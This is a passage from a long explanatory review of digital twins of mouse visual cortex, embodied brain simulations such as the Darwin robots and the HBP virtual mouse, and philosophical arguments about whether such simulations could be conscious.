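With less than 30 minutes of video for each new mouse, the median score passed 0.65 in all of them. A score of 0.65 means that the twin captures only about 40% of the variance a perfect model could explain. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes of video to reach the same score. The twin also predicted responses to artificial stimuli, though no part of it had been trained on any. After 16 minutes of natural video, its median score for small drifting patches of stripes was above 0.55. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for one orientation, the preferred angle in the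 twin was typically within 4° of the real one.

The 512 weights also contain some information about anatomy. A simple classifier using only the weights assigned neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. Other studies used the weights to predict which cells connect and what the dendrites of some layer 4 cells look like. A twin can provide information about dendrites even though it doesn't simulate them, because cells with different shapes tend to respond to different features.

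### Prediction, intervention and explanation

The twin predicts responses to a new video better than the Allen model does. The Allen model can match the spread of firing rates in a class of cells, but none of its cells corresponds to a particular cell in a particular mouse. Predicting the responses of single neurons saves a lot of experimental time with animals. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* tested a predictive model with 10,000 image crops per neuron, which would be hard to do with a living mouse.

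Mechanistic simulations can predict the effects of interventions inside a cell. When Shai and colleagues halved the calcium conductance in their model's apical dendrite, a burst became a single spike. The twin's equation has no term for this conductance, so the twin can't predict the effect of halving it. Researchers could retrain the network on recordings from mice given a drug that blocks calcium channels, but the drug's effect would then be part of the training data rather than a prediction.

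Wang's twin can't predict the effect of silencing a whole neuron either. No neuron's response appears in the equation for any other neuron, so deleting half of them would not change the predicted responses of the rest. Isbister and colleagues cut the synapses from layer 4 to layer 2/3 in their simulation, but the twin has no synapses between recorded neurons to cut. Some other fitted networks do predict some neurons' activity from that of others, but those predictions can rely on correlations between neurons that don't drive each other.

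A fitted network can help researchers plan an intervention if they specify the intervention's physical effect separately. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used an artificial network to choose which electrode to activate in a monkey's visual cortex, and which images to show, to change the monkey's behaviour as much as possible. The rule for how the current affects nearby tissue came from earlier stimulation experiments. That rule works for a patch of cortex, but it doesn't separate effects on a cell's dendrite from effects on its soma.

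The twin also does little to explain how the cortex produces its responses. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts AI models with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which both predicted the shape of a spike and explained it by the flow of sodium and potassium. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare accurate fitted models to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' movements from a false theory. They acknowledge the anatomical information in Wang's twin but say that it does not reveal how cortical circuits compute.

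In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that predict neural activity with similar accuracy also work similarly inside. They trained eight networks on the same recordings from three mice, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of the networks predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But Lima and colleagues could read the orientation of a striped pattern from the first network's internal activity 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the second. Better predictors tended to do better on such tests, but with only eight networks, the strength of that relationship is uncertain.

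Mechanistic models can also fit the data for the wrong reasons. Hay and colleagues found 899 acceptable models of one cell, and several models of sleep produce the same rhythm in different ways. But the parts of a mechanistic model stand for things an experimenter can measure, so an experiment can show which version is wrong. A hidden unit in the twin's core is much harder to match to anything in a mouse.

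The twin generalises to new mice and new images, probably because, as The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests, the collective activity patterns of neurons are similar across animals. But all its data come from awake mice watching a screen, so there is no reason to trust its predictions for sleep or anaesthesia. Serre and Pavlick describe a related failure, in which networks trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but did badly on other problems that can be solved with the same laws of motion.

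A mechanistic model can predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has recorded. For example, the Blue Brain circuit correctly predicted how lowering calcium would change activity in a brain slice. But such predictions can easily fail. Hay and colleagues' channel densities gave the wrong behaviour in a second cell of a slightly different shape.

### Training the Allen model on visual tasks

A model can keep the anatomy and still be trained with the methods of artificial intelligence. In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) trained the point-neuron version of the Allen V1 model, with 51,978 neurons, on five tasks rather than on recordings. The tasks were to distinguish small differences in orientation, recognise handwritten digits, detect a change between natural images, detect a change between striped patterns, and determine whether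 more cues had appeared on the left or the right.

Chen and colleagues assigned a pool of 30 excitatory cells in layer 5 to each possible answer, and the pool that fired most gave the network's answer. Training changed synaptic strengths but could not add or remove connections, or turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks. In some tests, the researchers also trained a separate "readout", which computes a weighted sum of the cells' activity.

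| Synapses inside the network | How the answer is read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Layer 5 pools | About 42%, the chance level |
| Original | Trained readout from the layer 5 pools | 54% |
| Original | Trained readout from all neurons | 87% |
| Trained | Layer 5 pools | 94% |
| Trained | Trained readout from all neurons | 98% |

The third row shows why judging a network by its output can be misleading. The original network couldn't do the tasks through its own layer 5 cells, but a trained readout with access to every neuron made it appear able to do them.

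Because the model has identifiable parts, Chen and colleagues could replace some of them and retrain it. Replacing the 111 types of neuron with two reduced performance only moderately. Replacing the layers and mostly local wiring with random connections made the model learn much more slowly and lowered its final accuracy more. This suggests that the cortex's layered wiring is useful. Wang's twin can't be used for this test because it has no such wiring to replace.

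The trained synapses are less realistic than the wiring diagram. Training raised the median strength of inhibitory synapses from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamperes, a factor of 160, and lowered that of excitatory synapses by about 30%. Average firing rates stayed realistic, but nobody has shown that synapses in a mouse have these strengths. As in the Allen model on which the network is based, the neurons have no dendrites, and the thalamus sends signals to the cortex but receives none back.

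### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest new digital twin project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, focuses on people. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched it on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

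The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten campaigns, each adding a new area of mental function to one model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will scan them with a 7-tesla MRI machine, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and separately with a wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields every millisecond. The team will test the model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models.

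The institute's super-resolution hypothesis is that a network made to match both kinds of scan as well as behaviour might show brain activity in finer detail than either scan, rivalling recordings from inside the skull. This is doubtful, because both scanners measure the combined activity of very many neurons, and many different patterns of firing would give the same signals. Only electrodes in the brain, which some patients have for medical reasons, could show whether the added detail is real.

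The team also hopes to predict how the brain responds when disturbed. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, quotes the Stanford researcher Daniel Yamins asking where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. Recordings of people watching, listening and talking show which brain activities occur together, but it is hard to tell from these alone what would happen if a doctor changed one of them. As of 11 November, the team was still awaiting ethics approval to recruit participants.

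The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the scientific use and feasibility of the project and others like it. In March 2026, Meta released a model that predicts how the brain responds to sights and sounds, which it calls a digital twin of human neural activity in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026). Mesa (2026), in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help explain the brain. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this question in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, along with whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

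### Whether accuracy counts towards consciousness

Wang's twin could predict every response perfectly and still not meet the requirements of dendritic integration theory. It predicts a single response for each neuron, so it has no apical dendrite to couple to the soma. Its video input goes directly to the core, with no thalamus in between, and the core sends nothing back. The modulation module can strengthen responses when the pupil widens, but this reproduces an effect of arousal without the chemicals or cells that cause it. On the dendritic and thalamocortical theories, the twin's accuracy is therefore not evidence of consciousness.

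In most sessions the microscope scanned each neuron about six times a second, or once every 160 ms. The events in BAC firing are only 5–10 ms apart, so the recordings can't show whether a cell fired a burst or the same number of separate spikes, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

The dynamic core hypothesis requires reentry, but the neurons in Wang's twin exchange no signals. The hypothesis's measure of neural complexity uses only the statistics of activity, so a twin that reproduced those statistics exactly would get the same score as the cortex. A recording of the cortex played back on a screen would also get that score, even though no neuron in it affects any other.

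A computational functionalist could reply that this puts too much weight on anatomy. On this view, an apical dendrite matters only for what it does, such as combining context with sensory input and strengthening some signals, so a network that performed the same computation with other parts would lack nothing important. This reasonably answers the objection that a twin has no dendrites, but it doesn't show that any existing twin is conscious. Functionalists care about the computation that produces an output, and Lima and colleagues' results show that networks with nearly equal prediction scores can differ internally. Wang's twin also covers only part of the visual system. It doesn't make decisions or produce reports, so it lacks much of what most functionalists think consciousness involves.

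One way to state what a twin would have to preserve is this condition:

$$\varphi(B(s)) = M(\varphi(s))$$

Here $s$ is the state of the brain at one moment and $B(s)$ is its state a moment later. The function $\varphi$ translates brain states into model states, and $M$ advances the model by one step with the same input. The condition requires that translating the brain's state and then advancing the model gives the same result as letting the brain advance and then translating its new state. This must hold both for states that occur naturally and for those an experimenter creates, for example by silencing part of the thalamus. A prediction score is a much weaker test, because it compares only the outputs, and only in situations like those in the recordings.

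The disagreement is about how much detail $\varphi$ may discard. Under dendritic integration theory, $\varphi$ must keep separate variables for the soma and the apical dendrite, and something that controls the coupling between them. A functionalist might accept a coarser translation, but not an arbitrary one. For example, if nothing in the model's state reflects a calcium spike, two brain states that would evolve differently can translate into the same model state, and the condition fails.

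To build a twin that met the condition, researchers would probably have to start from a biologically realistic design, as Serre and Pavlick suggest, and train it, much as Chen's and Ito's groups did with their V1 networks. Replacing the layer 5 cells in such a network with Whyte and colleagues' two-compartment cells, and closing the loop through the thalamus, would supply the missing variables. The training data would need to include recordings from dendrites and thalamic cells, and the best test would be an intervention left out of the training. For example, if silencing the posteromedial nucleus uncoupled the model's dendrites, as it does in mice, and the builders had not put that effect in by hand, this would be good evidence that the twin had the right organisation. Such a twin would be a mechanistic model with trained parameters, and supporters of causal-structure theories could still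 object to the computer running it.

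## Connecting a simulated cortex to a body

Most of the cortical models described so far don't control anything. Their input comes from a script, a recording or a random-number generator, and their output is saved to a file. Gerald Edelman thought that anyone trying to build a conscious machine should give it a body and a world to explore, and his institute in San Diego built robots with simulated brains.

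### Closing the loop

Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, describe two feedback loops behind animal behaviour. One links the nervous system and the body: a muscle contracts, and sensors inside it register the change. The other links the body and its surroundings: the animal turns its head and sees something new. To reproduce both, a simulation repeats four steps:

1. The program converts sensor readings, such as the brightness of a pixel or the angle of a joint, into firing rates for a set of input neurons.
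2. The simulated circuit runs for a short time, for example 20 ms.
3. The program converts the spikes of certain output neurons into muscle activations or wheel speeds.
4. The body moves, in the real world or in a physics simulator, and the sensors give new readings.

For step 3, Feldotto, Eppler and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*, used a model neuron that adds up incoming spikes but never fires. In essence, it works like this:

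$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\frac{V}{\tau} + w\sum_j \delta(t - t_j), \qquad a = \min(1, \max(0, V))$$

Each spike, at time $t_j$, raises the voltage $V$ by $w$, and $V$ then decays over time $\tau$. The program limits $V$ to between 0 and 1 and uses the result, $a$, as the muscle's activation. A rapid burst therefore produces a higher peak than the same number of spikes spread over a longer time.

### Thirty times slower than life

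Suppose the simulated circuit runs 30 times slower than real time, roughly the speed of the Fugaku mouse cortex simulation. If it sends a command to a physical robot every 20 ms of simulated time, the commands arrive 0.6 seconds apart. A robot moving at half a metre per second then travels 30 cm between commands instead of 1 cm.

Balancing is harder still. If a pole of length $L$ with a weight on top starts to fall, its tilt grows roughly as

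$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/L}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the tilt at the start and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a one-metre pole that starts at 1°, a circuit that responds within 100 ms catches it at 1.05°. If the circuit runs 30 times slower, its response comes after three seconds, but the pole is lying flat after about 1.7. A robot on wheels can creep along to suit a slow brain, but it can't slow down a falling pole or a person walking past.

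A virtual body avoids the problem because the physics simulator can pause. It advances by 20 ms, then stops until the circuit has done the same, so the virtual pole has tilted only to 1.05° when the response arrives. The circuit behaves just as it would on a faster computer, but an hour of experience takes 30 hours to simulate, and a month takes two and a half years.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller than the mouse cortex. The motor cortex model in *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* runs about 7,200 times slower, so a month of experience would take 600 years to simulate.

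### The Darwin robots

Edelman wanted his devices to explore the real world, so their simulated brains had to run in real time. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes two of these devices, Darwin VII and Darwin X. Each simulated unit represents the average activity of about 100 neurons over about 200 ms, and computing each simulation cycle also took about 200 ms. The averaging made real-time control possible, but it removed single spikes and bursts, including everything that happens in BAC firing.

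Darwin VII was a wheeled robot with a camera, microphones and a gripper that measured how well a metal block conducted electricity, which served as its sense of taste. Striped blocks conducted well and "tasted" good, while blocks with blobs conducted poorly and "tasted" bad. At first, only taste made the robot accept or avoid a block. A "value system", modelled on the brain's neuromodulators, responded to these tastes and adjusted the strength of synapses. After about ten encounters with each kind of block, the robot usually chose correctly by sight, before tasting the block.

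The robot Darwin X had a model of the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events and places. It had to find a platform that its camera couldn't see, using coloured strips on the walls as landmarks. An infrared sensor detected the platform only at close range. When Edelman's group removed the platform, a trained robot searched where the platform had been, as a trained rat does.

In a recording for Web of Stories, Edelman said his group never wrote algorithms to control its devices. This is an exaggeration, because he lists three behaviours that were built into Darwin VII. It drove forward by default, backed away from walls, and gripped any block that entered its gripper. A later soccer robot from the institute combined a simulated brain with conventional programs. It won all five games against a Carnegie Mellon team whose robot used artificial intelligence, but we can't tell from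 the wins how much the simulated brain contributed.

### The Human Brain Project's virtual mouse

The Human Brain Project's Neurorobotics Platform connects neural simulators to virtual bodies in a physics simulator. Its first virtual mouse had only "a simplified computer model of the mouse brain", according to IEET. The version that Feldotto and colleagues describe is much larger, with models of the motor and somatosensory cortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum. The thalamus and cortex send signals to each other. But all the cells are point neurons, and more than 80% are in the cerebellum, while about 153,000 are in the cortex.

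The mouse's body was fixed in place, with its left paw attached to a joystick. Eight muscles could move that limb's three segments. The limb stayed roughly still for half a second of simulated time. The program then sent strong random input to one group of cells in the motor cortex, their activity drove three muscles, and the limb pushed the joystick forward.

This is a weak demonstration of motor control. Neurogliaform cells, an inhibitory type in layer 1, drove the muscles, whereas in a living mouse motor commands leave the cortex through layer 5. The script also fixed the network's input in advance, so the limb's movement never affected the brain, although the platform supports such feedback. Feldotto and colleagues call their link between brain and body "naive". They mainly wanted to measure speed, and found that the brain always took longer to simulate than the body. Using more than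 about 32 parallel processes did not make the embodied simulation faster.

| | Darwin VII | Darwin X | Virtual mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 20,000 averaged units | 90,000 averaged units | 1 million point neurons |
| Synapses | 450,000 | 1.4 million | 1.59 billion |
| Task | Choose blocks by sight | Find a hidden platform | Push a joystick |
| Result | Over 90% correct after training | Median search time fell from 532 to 224 seconds | One scripted push |
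| Time to simulate one second | About 1 second | About 1 second | 21 seconds at best |

The virtual mouse has by far the largest network, but only the two robots learned anything in these experiments.

Other projects on the platform left out the cortex or simplified it. Antonietti (2022) gave the virtual mouse a spiking model of the whisker system that included sensory and motor cells of the face and brainstem but apparently no cortex. *Data-driven whole mouse brain modeling for multi-scale simulations*, a thesis that continued work from the Blue Brain Project, ultimately aims to run experiments with a virtual body in a virtual world. It uses point neurons for this, whereas Blue Brain had built its cortical circuits from branched cells.

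### Newer bodies with simplified brains

Work from 2025 and 2026 follows the same pattern. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Nagamori and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse forelimb to reach by imitating recorded movements, without a detailed cortex. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a realistic rat body, controlled by a model of spinal cord circuits, that learned to walk naturally through simple rewards. In *Mus siliconus*, Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026) propose a whole mouse with bones, muscles, tendons and touch. Its neurons would be Bonhoeffer–van der Pol oscillators, which reproduce the threshold and rhythm of a nerve cell with two variables instead of a full set of ion channels. The paper is a plan and reports no results from a finished mouse.

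Nobody seems to have published a cortical model with active dendrites that controls a body. The Fugaku mouse cortex has no body either.

One reason is speed. A search that took Darwin X 224 seconds would take nearly two hours at 30 times slower than real time, and almost 19 days at 7,200 times slower. Learning takes many such trials. Another reason is that the cortex moves muscles through the brainstem and spinal cord, and the rat model shows that a spinal circuit can produce much of walking without a cortex. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) treats how much biophysical detail such models need as an open question. Even if walking turns out to need very little, that wouldn't count against the dendritic theories, which are about conscious perception.

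Researchers are further along with flies because they have a complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain. According to Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, the company Eon connected a simulation of a fly's whole brain to a simulated fly body, which then performed several behaviours. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that in September 2026, programmers trained a network based on a fly's 166,000 neurons to play the video game Doom. But flies have no cortex or thalamus, so researchers can't use these models to test thalamocortical theories.

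### The 2011 proposal for a conscious artifact

In 2007, Edelman called a conscious artifact a "far-off goal". Just over three years later, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) argued in *Biology of consciousness* that there was enough evidence to consider designing and building one.

Their main reason was scientific. Nobody can trace every chain of cause and effect through the circuits behind consciousness in a living animal, but researchers can record every unit in an artifact. Edelman's group had already done this with Darwin X. They started from a unit that sent signals to the motor system, worked backwards to the units that had made it fire, and found a very large number of possible routes to the same response.

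The artifact would be a robot that explores and learns by itself. Its simulated brain would have a dynamic core and a value system like those described above. It would also have a global workspace to broadcast information, as in Bernard Baars's theory. The three researchers thought the dynamic core could explain how the brain implements a global workspace. They wanted to explain primary consciousness, the awareness of a present scene that animals without language can have.

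On this account, contact with the world gives experiences something to be about, and signals from the body give rise to a self. The brain predicts what it will sense when the body moves and compares that prediction with what it actually senses. A match indicates that the animal caused the movement. A simulated cortex with no body could have rich internal activity but could not make this comparison.

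Their benchmark for success was mental imagery, such as rotating an object in the mind or rehearsing an action without performing it, which they thought would be "suggestive of consciousness". Reentry allows a visual area to repeat its earlier response to something seen, without any new input, and researchers could look for such repeats in the artifact's recorded activity.

But imagery is a weak test. A simple associative network can recover a stored pattern from a fragment, and an ordinary graphics program can rotate a shape. Some people who are plainly conscious also report having no visual imagery. The test would be more convincing if the robot's builders had not designed imagery into it and the robot used imagery to solve unfamiliar problems.

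Edelman and colleagues didn't know how many neurons the artifact would need. If it needed many millions, with billions of synapses, computing power might be a limit, but they thought far fewer might be enough for a single ability such as imagery. A small network of averaged units could perhaps form a dynamic core, though it would not satisfy the dendritic theories.

They also rejected the "hard problem", the question of why brain processes come with experience. In their view, experiences are discriminations that the dynamic core makes, such as telling warmth from green, and nothing further needs explaining. Someone who thinks the hard problem is real could accept every result from the artifact and still doubt that it felt anything. Edelman died in 2014, and nobody seems to have built the machine he and his colleagues described.

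### Dreaming and paralysis

Dreams are an objection to the claim that consciousness requires a body. People often have vivid dreams in REM sleep, even though the brainstem blocks most movement and little outside information affects what they experience. People with locked-in syndrome can't speak or move their limbs, but many can answer questions with their eyes. Some surgical patients have woken up while drugs kept their muscles paralysed, and remembered it afterwards.

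These cases show that consciousness doesn't require current movement, and dreams suggest it needs little input from the outside world. Edelman and colleagues can accept both points. They note that parts of the motor system are active when someone intends or imagines a movement without making it. They also think motor signals have reached the dynamic core since an animal first began to control its muscles. On this view, dreamers and paralysed people are conscious partly because of what their brains learned from having a body.

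The reply is reasonable but hard to test on people, because everyone who dreams or lives with paralysis has always had a body, and their brains still receive signals from the heart, lungs and gut. So these cases don't rule out that consciousness requires having had a body, or having a living one now.

It is also unclear why the past should matter. If a body matters only because it shapes the brain's synapses, a simulation that started with the same synapses wouldn't need the history. If the history matters in itself, an exact working copy of an adult brain would be unconscious when first switched on, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, history helps determine what an experience is about. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued something similar in 1987 with his "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person, created by lightning. He thought that its words and thoughts would at first have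 no meaning, because it had never encountered the things they seemed to refer to.

Nobody knows how to set the synapses of a simulated cortex to match those of an experienced animal. Training the cortex in a body, rather than on random noise as Izhikevich and Edelman did, may be the only way to get them right. Feldotto and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Yamada and colleagues connected 2.6 million point neurons to the simulated body of a human fetus at 32 weeks and compared what the cortex learned from touch inside and outside the womb.

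A similar experiment could test the argument from dreams. Researchers could train one copy of a network in a virtual body and another on noise with the same average firing rates, then disconnect both and compare their activity. If only the first replayed or recombined patterns from its training, this would show that embodiment had given it something like the content of dreams, though not that it was dreaming.

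## Do existing simulations meet the requirements, and would that be enough?

The dendritic and thalamocortical theories set six requirements for a simulation, and the table below compares six of the main models against them. "Present" means a model meets the requirement, even with simple equations, and "approximated" means it meets part of it. "Absent" means the model lacks a component needed to meet the requirement. "Unreported" means it may meet the requirement, but no published test shows whether it does.

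| Requirement | Izhikevich–Edelman | Blue Brain cortex | Allen V1 | Fugaku mouse cortex | Hill–Tononi | Whyte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. BAC firing in layer 5 | Unreported: dendrites spike, but no BAC test | Unreported: realistic back-propagation, but no BAC test | Absent: passive dendrites | Absent: channels only at the soma | Absent: point neurons | Present: coincident input causes bursts |
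| 2. Coupling that switches on and off | Absent: nothing controls it | Absent: nothing controls it | Absent: no calcium spikes to couple | Absent: no calcium spikes to couple | Absent: no dendrites | Present: thalamic spikes open a gate |
| 3. Closed core and matrix loops, with delays | Approximated: both loops, but all thalamic axons resemble core axons | Absent: thalamus only sends | Absent: thalamus only sends | Absent: no thalamus | Approximated: simplified loops | Approximated: matrix loop only, no delays |
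| 4. Feedback from other areas to layer 1 | Approximated: whole-cortex connections, few synapses | Approximated: from other touch areas only | Approximated: replayed spikes from one area | Approximated: connections from a region-level map | Approximated: two areas, no tufts | Absent: random input instead |
| 5. Control of waking and sleep-like states | Unreported: has acetylcholine, but no test of sleep | Approximated: a 2018 version slows down at low acetylcholine | Absent: constant background | Absent: no neuromodulators | Present: modeller changes conductances | Absent: no sleep-like state |
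| 6. Lasting activity, both integrated and differentiated | Unreported: activity lasts, but no complexity score | Unreported: no complexity score | Unreported: no complexity score | Unreported: no complexity score | Unreported: pulse tests came in a later model | Unreported: integration measured only in a related network |

Only Whyte and colleagues' network meets the first two requirements, which matter most to dendritic integration theory, but it can't switch from waking to sleep activity. Hill and Tononi's model can make that switch, but its cells have no dendrites. The sixth requirement has the least evidence, although it may be the easiest to test, since a researcher only has to apply a pulse and analyse the activity that follows.

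None of these simulations meets every requirement. A modeller could probably build one that meets them all without using a supercomputer, because published models already contain some version of each part. A few thousand two-compartment cells in two cortical areas, connected with realistic delays to core, matrix and reticular cells, might be enough if the model also included a variable for acetylcholine. If this network passed all six tests, the theories' supporters would have to decide whether it was conscious.

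### From a mechanism to a sufficient condition

The mechanism in dendritic integration theory is apical–somatic coupling. To conclude that the simulated network is conscious, one must also accept that this coupling, together with the other requirements, is sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary, and that calculating the coupling in a computer counts as having it.

The second claim may hold for some biological mechanisms and not others. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food. But Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that a calculator can add whole numbers without the biological features a brain relies on to add them. They accept that experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness, but argue that nobody has shown that the features that matter for consciousness are impossible in a non-biological system.

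### Aru, Larkum and Shine's three arguments

Aru and colleagues' 2023 paper is about large language models, but much of its reasoning applies to any program. Aru and Larkum helped found dendritic integration theory, so the paper is the best guide to what the theory's supporters would say about a simulation.

Their first argument is that animals perceive a world that matters to them, whereas a language model receives only coded text. They accept that engineers could give AI systems richer input, but doubt that more data would make the systems conscious. A person in a flotation tank has almost no sensory input and remains conscious, so they think a subject with its own needs and goals must exist before the input arrives. A simulated cortex that receives spikes from a simulated eye has more animal-like input than a language model, but it has no needs either.

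The second argument is about architecture:

1. Brains are the only systems that we can be sure are conscious.
2. In mammals, the evidence links consciousness to the thalamocortical system, the arousal system and, on dendritic integration theory, cells with two compartments.
3. Language models have none of these.
4. So there is little reason to think that language models are conscious.

The third premise would be false of the hypothetical network. That removes one reason to doubt that it is conscious, but doesn't show that it is, because the second premise concerns only what mammals need to be conscious.

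The third argument creates the real difficulty for simulations:

1. Anaesthesia abolishes consciousness but leaves the wiring of the thalamocortical system intact, so consciousness depends on particular processes as well as on structure.
2. One of these processes, apical–somatic coupling, takes place inside single cells.
3. Cells have many more levels of organisation, and all of them help to keep the organism alive.
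4. Software can't replace some biological processes. The example in the paper is the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells obtain energy from food, which needs real molecules.
5. Consciousness may be like this too. If so, a program that copies only the computations of a network has left consciousness out.

The first two steps are a good reason to include more of the cell in a model, and Whyte and colleagues' thalamic gate already does some of this. The last two steps need more support. The Krebs cycle example works because the cycle's product is physical. A program can calculate how much energy the cycle releases but can't supply any to a cell. The argument would have to establish that consciousness resembles energy in this respect, rather than the answer to a sum. Aru and colleagues say only that consciousness is "perhaps" similar, and they explicitly don't claim that software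 could never capture it.

They also argue that a living thing has "skin in the game". If respiration stops, the cell dies, and if enough cells die, so does the organism. A program loses nothing when someone shuts it down. This applies to a detailed cortical simulation as much as to a language model. A researcher could save every voltage to disk, switch off the computer for a year and continue from the same millisecond.

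### Biological computationalism

In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Aru developed this line of thought into a position they call biological computationalism. They agree that brains compute, but think that brains do so in a way that ordinary computers don't. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) carries their own summary, which lists three differences:

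- Brains combine discrete events with continuous change. Spikes alter voltages and chemical gradients, which in turn alter when the next spikes occur.
- Brains have no clean division between software and hardware. The same program can run on many kinds of chip, but changing a neuron's ion channels changes what the neuron computes.
- The need to save energy shapes the computation itself, including how the brain learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

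Milinkovic and Aru's conditions apply to the machine that runs a simulation rather than to the model. A compartmental model does well on the first two points, since its equations combine continuous voltages with discrete spikes, and a change to one calcium channel can alter the activity of the whole network. But a digital computer advances the voltages in steps, and the program would give much the same results on a different chip. By their standard, the hypothetical network would fail on ordinary hardware, however much detail it contained.

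A non-living system might still meet the requirements. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, suggest trying hardware that resembles neural tissue, or that computes with fluids or electric fields. They call their conditions "at best necessary", so a machine that met them might still not be conscious.

Their evidence includes recordings from which they estimated how tightly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its finer-scale activity. The dependence was stronger in waking than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, whereas ketamine sometimes preserved or even increased it. But it was also weaker in REM sleep, when people often dream vividly, so the measure may follow wakefulness more closely than consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects more generally that Milinkovic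 and Aru have not fully established why their three features should be part of what consciousness is, when they could be features of how biology produces it.

The case for requiring continuity seems especially weak. A digital computer can't follow the exact path of a chaotic system, because small errors grow. But a single extra spike would probably change the path of a living cortex too, and nobody thinks this would end the person's experience. Klatzmann and Doerig compare the brain to the climate. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day in ten years, but it can reproduce long-run weather patterns.

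Rounding errors are also much smaller than the noise in a real cell. A standard 64-bit number stores a voltage near −70 mV to within about 10<sup>−14</sup> mV. In a cell with a capacitance of 100 pF, random thermal motion alone shifts the voltage by about 0.006 mV, which is hundreds of billions of times as much. Using discrete time steps causes larger errors than rounding does, but modellers can reduce these by shortening the steps. If continuity matters for consciousness, it must therefore matter for some reason other than accuracy.

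### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them to regulate things like blood pressure and keep the organism alive. Seth thinks this regulation underlies emotion and the sense of being a self.

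He then argues that self-maintenance extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts. For example, some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen. Such a spike would both send a signal and help keep the cell alive, whereas a spike in any of the models in the table only sends a signal.

Seth distinguishes simulating a mechanism from implementing it. Just as simulating the weather doesn't make anything wet, simulating the brain mechanisms behind consciousness isn't guaranteed to produce consciousness unless computation is sufficient for it. A physical system that implemented the same mechanisms at the right level of detail would produce consciousness by definition, but nobody knows what that level is.

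Self-maintenance can't be the whole explanation, since liver cells maintain themselves too. Seth leaves open what separates conscious from unconscious life, and says his case "is not watertight". He also describes measures that could test part of it by estimating whether knowing a system's fine details helps to predict its large-scale behaviour. It doesn't in a working computer, because engineers design programs to run the same way whatever the transistors are doing. If fine details turned out not to matter in brains either, that would weaken both his case and Milinkovic and Aru's.

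| View | A digital simulation that met all six requirements | What else might be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious, if the requirements capture the right computation | Anything that performs that computation |
| Aru, Larkum and Shine | Might still leave out what matters | Possibly software, but with far more of the cell's complexity |
| Biological computationalism | Lacks necessary conditions | Hardware whose computation is inseparable from its physics |
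| Seth's biological naturalism | Very unlikely to be conscious | A machine that is in some sense alive |

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for the first row of the table is a thought experiment. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. By functional organisation he means a set of components, the states each can be in, and the way each state depends on earlier states and on input. What the components are made of doesn't matter. The argument runs as follows:

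1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Then they replace the next one, and so on. The person's behaviour never changes, because every chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced.
3. By the end, the person has a silicon brain. If the first step is right, their experience must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
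4. If it disappeared suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could have wiped out a whole field of experience. No known law of nature works like that.
5. If it faded gradually, there was a point at which the person's experience was faint. At a basketball game, they would see tepid pink while sincerely describing bright red uniforms. Their reasoning would be unimpaired, but they would be wrong about almost everything they experienced.
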